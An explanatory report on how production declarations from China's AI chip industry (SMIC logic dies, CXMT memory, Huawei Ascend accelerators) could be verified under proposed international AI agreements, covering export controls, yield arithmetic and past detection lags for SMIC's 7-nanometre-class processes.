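# Verifying production declarations from China's state-backed chipmakers

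## China's AI chip producers and what a production declaration is

China makes its own AI chips through a chain of companies. One designs the chip, others make the processor and the memory, and others join the parts. A production declaration is a state's formal statement of which plants make advanced chips and how many they made in a given period. Researchers designing possible international agreements on AI have proposed monitoring chips from the factory onwards, and declarations would be a natural place to start. As of December 2026 these are only proposals, and there is no public sign that any state must declare its chip output to another.

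### From wafer to accelerator

The best-known Chinese AI chips are Huawei's Ascend accelerators, processors built for training and running AI models. Huawei designs them but relies on other firms for most of the manufacturing. One example is the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026.

The logic dies in Huawei's 950DT, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, come from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. A SMIC fab (a chip factory) builds up circuits layer by layer on round silicon wafers, each of which holds many rectangular dies. Each 950DT needs two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. According to the research group Epoch AI, SMIC makes them on N+3, the latest of its 7-nanometre-class processes. "7-nanometre" is the name of a generation, not the size of any part of the chip. SMIC prints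 the circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines for the finer method, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore prints its finest layers in several passes, which slows the fab and raises the cost. The dies in Huawei's previous flagship, the 910C, were much larger, at about 665 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because a large die is more likely to contain a defect, which leaves fewer working dies on each wafer.

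The logic dies need very fast memory beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies with thousands of connections to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States lead the world market. China's main producer is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), followed by the smaller XMC. CXMT reportedly delivered samples of HBM3 to Huawei in 2025 (DIGITIMES, *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*). The Information reported that CXMT has since begun making the next generation, HBM3E, in small quantities (*China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). Hess (2026) put the yield, the share of output that works, at only 20 to 30 per cent in October (*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

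It is unclear whose memory is in a given 950DT. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT and XMC supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026, and smuggled foreign HBM is enough for another 80,000. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping its own HBM, whose source was not named. The 240,000 figure depends on another firm's wafer estimates, and Downing's report is a reason to suspect that it is too high. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays an account from smugglers, Huawei customers and others that Huawei has told some buyers to expect mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory in its next flagship, the 960DT. US rules bar both companies from selling that memory to China.

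The next step is advanced packaging. A packaging plant sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and joins them into one device. A failure at this step can waste good dies and memory. Chinese firms including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have built up this trade over decades of outsourced work. After testing, the finished package goes onto a board and into a server. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a wafer and the finished chip, so the accelerators completed in one quarter come from wafers started in an earlier quarter.

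Huawei's brand on a chip is poor evidence that the chip was made in China. A teardown (physical analysis to find out who made a chip and how) showed that the 910C contained logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo, and that Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before HBM controls took effect. Of the 1.5 million Ascends it estimates for 2026, some 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the rest of that stock, along with memory smuggled in 2025. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, a sister model of the 950DT that probably doesn't use HBM. The number of finished Ascends could therefore differ from the number made by Chinese fabs by hundreds of thousands in a single year, even if both are reported truthfully.

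SMIC will probably not remain the only logic producer of interest. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes a national effort to raise advanced output from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. The article doesn't give a period for either figure, but the industry usually counts wafers by the month. SMIC is copying its Shanghai methods at its Beijing plants. Hua Hong, the second-largest contract chipmaker, has joined the effort with some technical help from Huawei. In the south, PengXinWei runs pilot lines for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. Central and local governments help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets. A later section covers how state ownership and direction affect the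 credibility of a declaration.

### The export controls

This industry has grown under American restrictions. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods and technology. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, and that December it listed SMIC. In October 2022 it went beyond named firms and restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making advanced chips. In December 2024 it restricted HBM sales to China for the first time. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to firms at least half owned by listed companies in September 2025, then suspended that rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of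 End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The latest changes took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The same rule adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and gives fabs and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's advanced chip is not meant for a data centre.

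### Why an AI agreement might count chips

An agreement limiting AI development would need a way to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden system. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because advances in distributed training will let many sites work as one, a covert site may be hard to find, and the chips all pass through a narrow supply chain when they are made. They propose first locating the chips, through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring the fabs, and then continuing to monitor them. A production declaration would handle the first step for new chips, but chips already in use need a separate register.

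The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale AI training. Under Article VI, which covers production, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes, or could make, AI chips and related hardware, from the fabrication of HBM and logic dies through testing and packaging to assembly. It would also track each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. Production would have to stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. Chip sales between members would be presumed approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the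 consensus of the governing council, because a fab can keep producing for years after a state leaves the agreement. The council could also cap total annual output to prevent members from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

The article leaves the monitoring methods and the definitions of an AI chip and a production plant to an unwritten annex. It is partly modeled on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left a former missile plant. Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's purpose is harder to judge from the outside.

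Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, ASML makes all the EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate HBM. This argument is weaker for China than for the rest of the world, because SMIC makes the 950DT's logic dies without EUV machines and some of the memory may be Chinese. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging domestic supply chain as a caveat but still judge monitoring quite feasible. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The American and Chinese governments did hold talks in 2026, which are covered later with the export controls.

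### What a declaration would contain

Article VI includes no declaration form, but Article V, on chips already in use, comes closer to one. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would hand over a register of its larger chip clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Applied to factories, the same approach suggests a production declaration in four parts.

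| Part | What the state would report | Entries for the Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Every site that carries out a relevant step, with its operator and address | SMIC's N+3 fabs, HBM lines at CXMT and XMC, packaging and test sites |
| Processes | What each line can make, and its capacity | N+3 logic, HBM3 or HBM3E |
| Output | Wafers started, and working dies, memory stacks and packages finished in the period | Separate figures for logic, memory and finished chips |
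| Stocks | Dies, memory and finished chips in store at the start and end of the period, with their origin | Chinese and foreign HBM, unsold accelerators |

The wording of the first part affects which fabs a company must declare. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as "advanced". If a treaty required a list of advanced fabs and relied on the company's own labels, SMIC could truthfully list none. The MIRI wording avoids this by covering plants that could make AI chips as well as those that do, but it also includes many fabs whose business is phone chips.

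The declaration should include stocks because they link its other figures. For any component, the closing stock should equal the opening stock plus what the plants made and bought, minus what they used, sold or scrapped. A state could build chips for a year from stockpiled foreign memory, as Huawei did with the 910C, and without the opening stock outsiders could not reconcile its accelerator output with its memory production.

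### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can contain false statements or leave things out. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses "correctness" to mean that what a state declared is true, and "completeness" to mean that the state declared everything it should have.

Suppose a state declares one fab, with an output of 100,000 logic dies in a quarter, and inspectors check the records, count the dies and confirm the figure. If a second fab in another city made 30,000 dies that quarter and the declaration omits it, the declaration is correct but incomplete, and inspecting the first fab, however carefully, will not reveal the omission. A declaration can also be complete but incorrect, as when a state lists both fabs and all its stocks but enters 100,000 dies for a plant that made 120,000.

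Inspectors checking correctness begin with an address and a number, but to check completeness they have to look for a plant or warehouse that nobody has told them about. Even a long search that finds nothing leaves some doubt. Scher and colleagues see the same difficulty with data centres, where a state might undermine the search on its own territory. As a fallback in that case, they suggest intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

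Even small omissions from a declaration would matter. Epoch AI puts the 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A declaration that left out one per cent of these Ascends would omit 15,000 chips, or about 8,800 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a single site just below that size could hold all the missing chips. Under the draft's assumptions about efficiency, those chips would take about 32 hours to perform 10^24 operations, the level above which it forbids training. The real time would be longer because Huawei's software is less mature.

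## What a declared output figure measures, from wafers to finished AI chips

A declared figure can be true and still mislead, because a chip plant's output can be measured in several ways. Installed capacity is the number of wafers a fab could process in a month at full use. Wafer starts are the blank wafers that enter the line, and finished wafers are those that come out. Good dies are those that pass an electrical test, and packaged chips are the devices that still work after packaging. Some output is lost between stages, and how much depends on the process, the size of the die and the maturity of the line.

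### Capacity, wafers and chips

The usual unit, wafer starts per month, has two meanings. In *The chip landscape*, the OECD's survey of the world's fabs, it means the most wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of chip type, die size or yield. Elsewhere it means the number of wafers a fab actually starts. A fab that can process 10,000 wafers a month but has orders for 6,000 could truthfully declare either number.

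Wafers also come in different sizes. Advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers, but SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports all quantities in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch wafer as 2.25. A reader who missed that note would think SMIC's advanced output was more than twice its real size.

SMIC's latest quarterly figures show how little a company total reveals about AI chips. According to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had a monthly capacity of 1.117 million 8-inch equivalents, or about 496,000 12-inch wafers, and sold 3.03 million 8-inch equivalents in the quarter. It reported 97.3 per cent utilisation, calculated by dividing the wafers it produced by its own estimate of the quarter's capacity. That rate implies production of about 3.2 million, some 200,000 more than it sold. Part of the gap may be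 unsold wafers, since inventories grew during the quarter. Either number could truthfully be called "output".

None of these figures separates 7-nanometre-class wafers from older kinds. SMIC divides its wafer revenue by end use, region and wafer size, but not by process. Its capacity grew during the quarter by the equivalent of about 9,000 12-inch wafers a month. Nikkei Asia put China's advanced output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably 12-inch and per month. If all of SMIC's new capacity were for N+3, China's advanced capacity would have risen by about 45% or more. SMIC's published total would be the same if all the new capacity were for car and appliance chips, which would have left advanced capacity unchanged.

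Listing output by plant would only partly help, because one fab can run several processes. The OECD found that one of its commercial data suppliers, the industry association SEMI, records a single process size for each fab, often the finest available there. Another supplier lists several sizes for the same fab, with rough shares of capacity. Assigning all of a fab's capacity to its finest process would overstate advanced capacity. The OECD also thinks the databases probably understate China's total capacity, because companies have little incentive to disclose it.

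A declaration must also specify which wafers count. SMIC describes three stages for a new product: a small trial batch, then "risk production", in which it raises the yield and expands capacity, and finally mass production. All three stages can produce working chips. If a state reported only mass production, its declaration could be accurate and still omit months of output from a new AI chip.

Timing causes a similar problem. Epoch AI puts the time from wafer to chip at five months, so a fab that doubled its wafer starts in July would not raise the supply of finished accelerators until about December. If the fab stopped putting wafers into the line, chips would keep arriving for months.

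A chip count is also ambiguous, because it depends on the stage at which the chips are counted. University of North Dakota's *Chip Manufacturing Process (Cont.)*, a teaching page, uses the example of a wafer with 20 dies, of which 17 pass the first test and one more fails after packaging. The count could therefore be 20, 17 or 16. For SMIC's wafers, different companies may hold these counts, because SMIC delivers its products to the customer or to a packaging firm that the customer chooses. SMIC's records may not show how many working accelerators came from its wafers.

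### How SMIC prints its finest layers

Both capacity and yield depend on how SMIC makes the wafers. A lithography scanner shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The pattern left in the coating then protects some of the surface while an etching machine removes the rest. Pitch is the distance from one line in the pattern to the same point on the next. The best DUV scanners can print a pitch of about 80 nanometres in one exposure. The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, so SMIC needs another way to make them.

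The basic technique is self-aligned double patterning, which turns each printed line into two:

1. The scanner prints parallel lines, and an etching machine transfers them into a temporary layer. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. A deposition machine covers everything with a thin, even film, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing against the sides.
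4. A further etch removes the mandrels. Two narrow strips, called spacers, now stand where each mandrel stood, at half the original pitch.
5. The spacers act as a stencil for etching the layer underneath.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first set of spacers as the new mandrels. Each printed line becomes four, and the pitch falls to a quarter. Engineers call the method self-aligned because the lines keep their spacing without a second exposure that has to land exactly between them.

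SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the fins in N+3. A fin is a thin upright ridge of silicon through which a transistor's current flows. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) bought a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, cut it open and measured it. The fins in the processor cores could have come from more than one patterning scheme, but a simpler explanation fitted both these and the fins in a block of on-chip memory. In that explanation, the scanner prints lines at a pitch of 128 nanometres, the first round of spacers reduces the pitch to 64, and the second reduces it to 32. This is a reconstruction, because SMIC has not published the recipe.

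Spacers produce a regular grid, but a circuit needs gaps and line ends, so the fab has to remove parts of the grid using more masks and exposures. Each added exposure must line up with the patterns already on the wafer to within a few nanometres.

Ahmad and Wagner attribute the lowest wiring layer of SMIC's N+3 process, which has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, to quadruple patterning, and the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, to double patterning. The lowest wiring layer of TSMC's comparable N6 process has a looser pitch of about 40 nanometres and does not need quadruple patterning. SMIC's finer wiring helps give N+3 a density of about 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6, which uses EUV light for some layers. Part of the gain also comes from tighter circuit layouts, such as placing electrical contacts directly above the active part of a transistor.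 These densities are weighted averages for two standard circuit blocks, not counts of the transistors on a whole chip.

SMIC matches N6 on density but still trails the leading manufacturers. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reports that SMIC's N+3 process remains significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

This method matters for a declaration mainly because it takes up machine time. Each round of spacers occupies deposition and etching machines, and each cutting exposure occupies a scanner. SMIC's previous process, N+2, had a pitch of about 40 nanometres on the lowest wiring layer, which double patterning can reach. If SMIC moves a line from N+2 to N+3 without adding machines, the line can probably process fewer wafers than before. The next process may reduce the number again. Ahmad and Wagner expect that an N+4 would need quadruple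 patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and perhaps two. A capacity figure therefore applies only to the process the line was running when capacity was measured. Declared capacity could fall even if SMIC removed no machines, and inspectors would need to know which process the line was running to distinguish this from concealment.

Teardowns can help check a declared wafer count. TechInsights has reconstructed the complete set of lithography masks for N+3 from a phone chip. The number of masks gives a rough count of the scanner passes each wafer needs. Together with the number and speed of a fab's scanners, that count sets a ceiling on how many wafers the fab could have made.

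A longer process also creates more opportunities for defects. Misaligned exposures can break a circuit or join wires that should be separate. Very narrow trenches are hard to etch and fill with copper. The lowest wiring trenches in the Kirin 9030 narrow more towards the bottom than those above them, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute partly to the tight pitch and partly to deliberate design. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* also lists yield risk as one of the drawbacks of SMIC's methods. But a teardown cannot measure yield, because chips on sale have already passed their tests.

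### From one wafer to finished accelerators

Because SMIC publishes no yield for N+3, any calculation has to assume one. In a discussion of chip stacking, Epoch AI supposes that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020 dies work. That figure is illustrative rather than measured, and the Kirin 9020 is made on N+2, so the true yield for N+3 could be higher or lower.

The simplest yield formula treats defects as points that fall on the wafer at random, each of which ruins the die it hits. If D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area, the share of dies with no defect is:

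Y = e^(−A × D)

Under the Poisson model, a yield of 0.70 and a die area of 1.37 square centimetres give a defect density of D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same D gives a yield of 12 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die, as Epoch AI reports.

The next step is to find how many dies fit on a wafer. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too many, because rectangles at the edge of a circle are incomplete. A common correction, which AgentCalc's *Semiconductor Wafer Yield Calculator* uses, subtracts a term for the edge. For a wafer of diameter d:

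N = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

A 12-inch wafer is 300 millimetres across. For a die of 400 square millimetres, about the size of those in the Ascend 950, the first term is 176.7 and the second is 33.3, so subtracting leaves about 143 candidate dies. The yield formula gives e^(−4 × 0.26), or 35 per cent, so about 50 dies work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. For a die of 665 square millimetres, the size of those in the older 910C, the wafer fits only about 80 candidates. The yield falls to 18 per cent, so about 14 dies work, enough for seven chips.

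| Results for one 12-inch wafer | Phone processor, 137 mm² | Ascend 950 size, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C size, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 459 | 143 | 80 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Good dies | 321 | 50 | 14 |
| Logic dies in each chip | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chips before packaging losses | 321 | 25 | 7 |

A declaration of 1,000 finished wafers could mean 321,000 phone processors, 25,000 newer accelerators or 7,000 older ones, before packaging. The comparison supports Epoch AI's explanation of why Huawei shrank its dies. The newer accelerator uses 40 per cent less logic silicon per chip, yet a wafer yields about three and a half times as many chips.

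Packaging causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes an 80 per cent packaging yield when it estimates how many 910Cs Huawei could build from its memory stockpile. If the same rate applied to the 950, the 25,000 sets of dies from 1,000 wafers would become 20,000 working accelerators. The 5,000 failures would use up 10,000 good logic dies and any memory already attached to them. If a state declared 50,000 good dies and 20,000 finished chips, both figures could be correct and describe the same production.

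These results are less exact than they look. TechInsights' calculator for engineers also takes into account the width of the saw lanes between dies, the unusable rim of the wafer and the area of test structures. Excluding a 3-millimetre rim lowers the count of 400-square-millimetre dies from 143 to about 137. The die's shape matters too, as *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) showed by comparing the common formulas with exact counts. But these errors are small, and inspecting a real wafer would remove them.

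The yield model is a larger source of error. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may hit the same die and leave its neighbours intact. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* warns that a plain Poisson model is badly pessimistic for large chips. Engineers often use a negative binomial model instead, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) gives in this form:

Y = (1 + D × A ÷ c)^(−c)

Here c describes the clustering, and a smaller c means more clustering. If c is 2 and the 137-square-millimetre die still has a yield of 70 per cent, the 400-square-millimetre die has a yield of 41 per cent, and a wafer supplies 29 two-die chips instead of 25. For the 665-square-millimetre die, the number of chips per wafer rises from seven to ten. Someone who knew the phone chip's yield exactly could still misjudge output of the larger accelerator by 40 per cent by choosing the wrong model.

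If a processor has many identical cores, designers can also make a damaged die usable by including spare cores or selling the die with some cores switched off. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses simulation to estimate the yield of dies with spare parts, because defect density alone no longer determines how many can be sold. A declaration would need to define "good die" to include these partly working dies. Otherwise a state could classify an accelerator with two dead cores as scrap and keep it.

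### The figures that make a declaration testable

A single output number gives an inspector almost nothing to test. Besides the capacity, wafer starts, working dies and finished packages in the four-part declaration, a state would have to report, for each production line and each product:

- the process to which each capacity figure applies, with the capacity in 12-inch wafers a month
- wafers finished and scrapped, with trial and risk production counted throughout, and the number still in the line when the period began and ended
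- the die's dimensions and the number of candidates on each wafer
- dies tested, partly working and rejected, with the pass criteria and what became of the rejects
- packages started and failed, with the number of logic dies in each.

Inspectors could then check the numbers against one another. The balance of opening and closing stocks also applies to wafers still in the line. The number of finished wafers multiplied by the number of candidate dies per wafer should equal the number of dies sent for testing. The number of good dies should equal the total in working packages, in failed packages, in stock and with other owners. Each entry also needs dates so that inspectors can match a batch of chips with the wafers it came from.

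Most of these entries have a physical limit. The fab's machines cap the number of wafers, die and wafer geometry fixes the number of candidate dies on each wafer, and someone can count the packages. Yield is much less constrained, since it can lie anywhere between zero and 100 per cent, and the evidence for it is a test record that the fab or its contractor produces. A rejected die can look the same as a good one. By tightening the pass criteria, a plant could record working dies as rejects without altering any wafer records.

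A low yield would not be suspicious in itself. Yields on a difficult process often start low and change from month to month, and SMIC lists yield improvement as one of the main purposes of risk production. An inspector who saw the declared yield rise from 25 per cent in one quarter to 35 per cent in the next might be seeing ordinary progress or a false figure for the first quarter.

In the worked example, a fab with a true yield of 35 per cent that declared 25 per cent would report about 36 good dies per wafer instead of 50. The missing 14 would be enough for seven accelerators. Over 10,000 wafers, that would be 70,000 accelerators, or 56,000 after packaging losses at Epoch AI's rate. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950DT at roughly half an H100, so the hidden accelerators would amount to about 28,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre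 just over a third that size. The state would still need memory and packaging capacity for the hidden accelerators, but its declaration would account for every wafer.

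## How long Chinese process advances went undetected: the Kirin 9000S and other cases

Outsiders have learned about SMIC's advanced processes mainly by buying products and taking the chips apart. The detection lag is the time between first production and confirmation by outsiders. Lags in past cases give a rough idea of how long a false declaration could go undetected if nobody could inspect the fabs.

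One chip can have several detection lags. An existence lag ends when outsiders show that a fab can make chips by a new process, and an origin lag ends when they show who made a particular part. A single sample is enough for either. A volume lag ends when outsiders show that a fab makes the chips in large numbers, which requires evidence about thousands of wafers. Public estimates of volume for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes exist, but some differ widely, and there is no confirmed count.

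### The bitcoin miner

SMIC gave some early notice of N+1, the first of these processes. According to the technology news site Appuals, SMIC announced a 7-nanometre process in early 2020 and a finished N+1 design, with the chip designer Innosilicon, later that year. Announcements like these don't show that a fab is selling chips. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for paying clients, published proof in July 2022 in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. SMIC had been making the MinerVa chip since at least July 2021, according to Stratfor's *China* (2022), so the existence lag was at least a year.

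The delay may be partly due to how few people buy bitcoin-mining hardware. *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022) quotes TechInsights calling the chip a "low-volume production product". The find also showed less than the headlines suggested, because a mining chip is mostly one simple circuit repeated many times, with little of the dense memory that a phone or AI processor needs. TechInsights thought N+1 might lead to a process with such memory but had not yet seen one. From July 2022 the public knew that SMIC could make 7-nanometre features, but not whether it could make a modern phone processor.

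### The Mate 60 Pro

Some forecasters expected Huawei to return to 5G phones in 2023. Mo's *Is Huawei preparing a return to 5G smartphones?* cites an October 2022 Financial Times report that Huawei could relaunch them the following year. In a July 2023 Reuters report carried by The Hindu, three research firms said they expected Huawei to do so by the end of the year with chips from SMIC. One firm expected SMIC to use its N+1 process, with a yield below 50 per cent and enough chips for 2 to 4 million phones. Another thought 10 million possible. The firms were right about the manufacturer and the date, but SMIC used a newer process than N+1.

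Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Huawei advertised satellite calls in the phone's published specifications but gave no information about the processor's power, according to a Reuters report on TechCentral. Buyers started posting speed tests and teardown videos. TechInsights also obtained a phone, and by 3 September, according to Asia Times, it had identified SMIC as the maker of the processor, the Kirin 9000S.

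TechInsights says it analysed the phone within 24 hours. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2 per cent more than the Kirin 9000, an older Huawei processor that TSMC had made. Identifying features on the die suggested that SMIC had made it. The first measurements showed structures finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process but coarser than those of 5-nanometre chips. The analysts then measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the fins and the lowest wires, and concluded that the chip was made with N+2, a 7-nanometre-class process.

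The confirmation came less than a week after the phone went on sale, but SMIC had started the wafers well before that. If phone processors took the same five months from wafer to finished product that Epoch AI gives for accelerators, SMIC would have started the first wafers around the end of March. Phone processors might take less time because they skip HBM packaging, but Huawei also had to build up stock for the launch. The existence lag for N+2 was therefore probably several months, even though the teardown was about as fast as possible.

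US officials were slower to accept the finding in public. On 5 September the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the government needed more information about the chip's "character and composition" (CNN, 2023). A Commerce Department spokesperson referred to a "purported 7nm chip" in a statement printed by the trade newsletter WTTL. Two weeks later Raimondo no longer questioned the chip itself. She told a House hearing that she had been "upset" by the announcement, and that the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale" (U.S. House of Representatives, hearing transcript).

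Officials held to this view for at least another six months. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, again described SMIC's process as low-yield, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*. He said only "We'll assume that it was SMIC" about who made the chip. Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024) reported that US officials still described the phone that August as technically underwhelming and more of a propaganda tool.

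### The dispute about volume

Raimondo's statement concerned missing evidence, and there was indeed little public evidence of large volumes. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) argued in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the process had a good yield. Their contacts in China had mentioned a defect density of about 0.14, presumably per square centimetre. They thought the transistors in TechInsights' images looked too clean and uniform for a low-yield process. Posts on Chinese forums also suggested that performance varied little between phones, a sign that Huawei had not loosened its pass criteria to accept weak chips. Patel and colleagues conceded that none of this was conclusive, but they dismissed as nonsense some commentators' claim that only 10 per cent of the dies worked.

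The number of wafers SMIC needed depended heavily on its yield. A 12-inch wafer holds about 596 candidate dies of 107 square millimetres. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula from the previous section gives a yield of 86 per cent, or about 513 working dies per wafer. At a 10 per cent yield, only about 60 would work. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* contains a forecast of more than one million units by the end of 2023, based on market analysis rather than laboratory work. For a million phones, SMIC would have needed about 2,000 wafers at the high yield and about 17,000 at the low one. A processor examined in the laboratory would have looked much the same at either yield.

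Patel and colleagues also tried to estimate capacity from the number of scanners. They had heard that SMIC's first 7-nanometre fab would have 15 advanced DUV scanners by mid-2024, and they assumed that each could expose 165 layers an hour and that each wafer needed 60 exposures. Running around the clock, 15 scanners would then handle about 30,000 wafers a month. But this estimate relies on hearsay for the number of scanners and leaves out the time real fabs lose to maintenance and rework. Nikkei Asia later put advanced output in all of China at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, which suggests that the estimate was too high, or at least too early.

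Huawei's later phone processors also count against the claim that the phone was mainly propaganda. Ahmad and Wagner list two, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, made on the same N+2 process. SMIC evidently kept N+2 running through several product generations, although the list does not show how many wafers that took.

### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips

In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC logic die in the Ascend 910B, a chip observers had assumed SMIC made. As heise online's *Surprise* describes, TechInsights found the die by buying an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and grinding down its processor. The public learned of this on 22 October through Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) and other press reports. TechInsights had informed TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department a couple of weeks before the news broke, according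 to The Japan Times (2024).

The origin lag depends on the starting point. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had spotted the 910B in servers as early as 2022, Bloomberg reported, and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units in 2023. But nobody has shown that those first chips contained TSMC dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* dates TSMC's production to 2023 and 2024. Counted from some point in 2023, the lag was 10 to 22 months. During that time, anyone who attributed every 910B to SMIC would have overstated SMIC's output.

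The teardown also did not show how Huawei had obtained the dies. heise online listed three possibilities: Huawei was using dies it had stored since 2020, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through another company, or SMIC could copy TSMC more exactly than anyone had thought. Huawei denied making chips through TSMC after the 2020 rules took effect and added that it had "never launched the 910B chip". Other evidence showed that Huawei had gone through an intermediary.

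The 2025 teardown of the 910C found more TSMC dies along with the Korean memory, correcting an earlier Tom's Hardware claim that the chip had a single compute die and "nothing to do with TSMC". According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one.

Bloomberg read the 910B find as a sign that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips of its own. That is compatible with a good yield on smaller phone chips. Even at 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the simple formula gives a yield of only 39 per cent for a die as large as the 910C's.

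### The Kirin 9030

SMIC's next process, N+3, became publicly known in much the same way as N+2. Huawei gave few technical details when it launched the Mate 80 Pro Max, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025). Observers had speculated for months about whether its processor, the Kirin 9030, used a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre one or an improved N+2. On 11 December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3. Ahmad and Wagner published their detailed measurements six months later.

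| Case | First known production or sale | First public confirmation | Who confirmed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 process in a bitcoin miner | In production by July 2021 | July 2022 | TechInsights | At least a year |
| N+2 process in the Kirin 9000S | Phone launched 29 August 2023; start of production unknown | 3 September 2023 | TechInsights | Five days from launch, probably months from production |
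| TSMC die in the Ascend 910B | Die made in 2023–24 | 22 October 2024 | TechInsights, reported by Bloomberg | 10 to 22 months from a start in 2023 |
| TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C | Same die, made in 2023–24 | 2025 | TechInsights, reported by Notebookcheck | One to three years from a start in 2023 |
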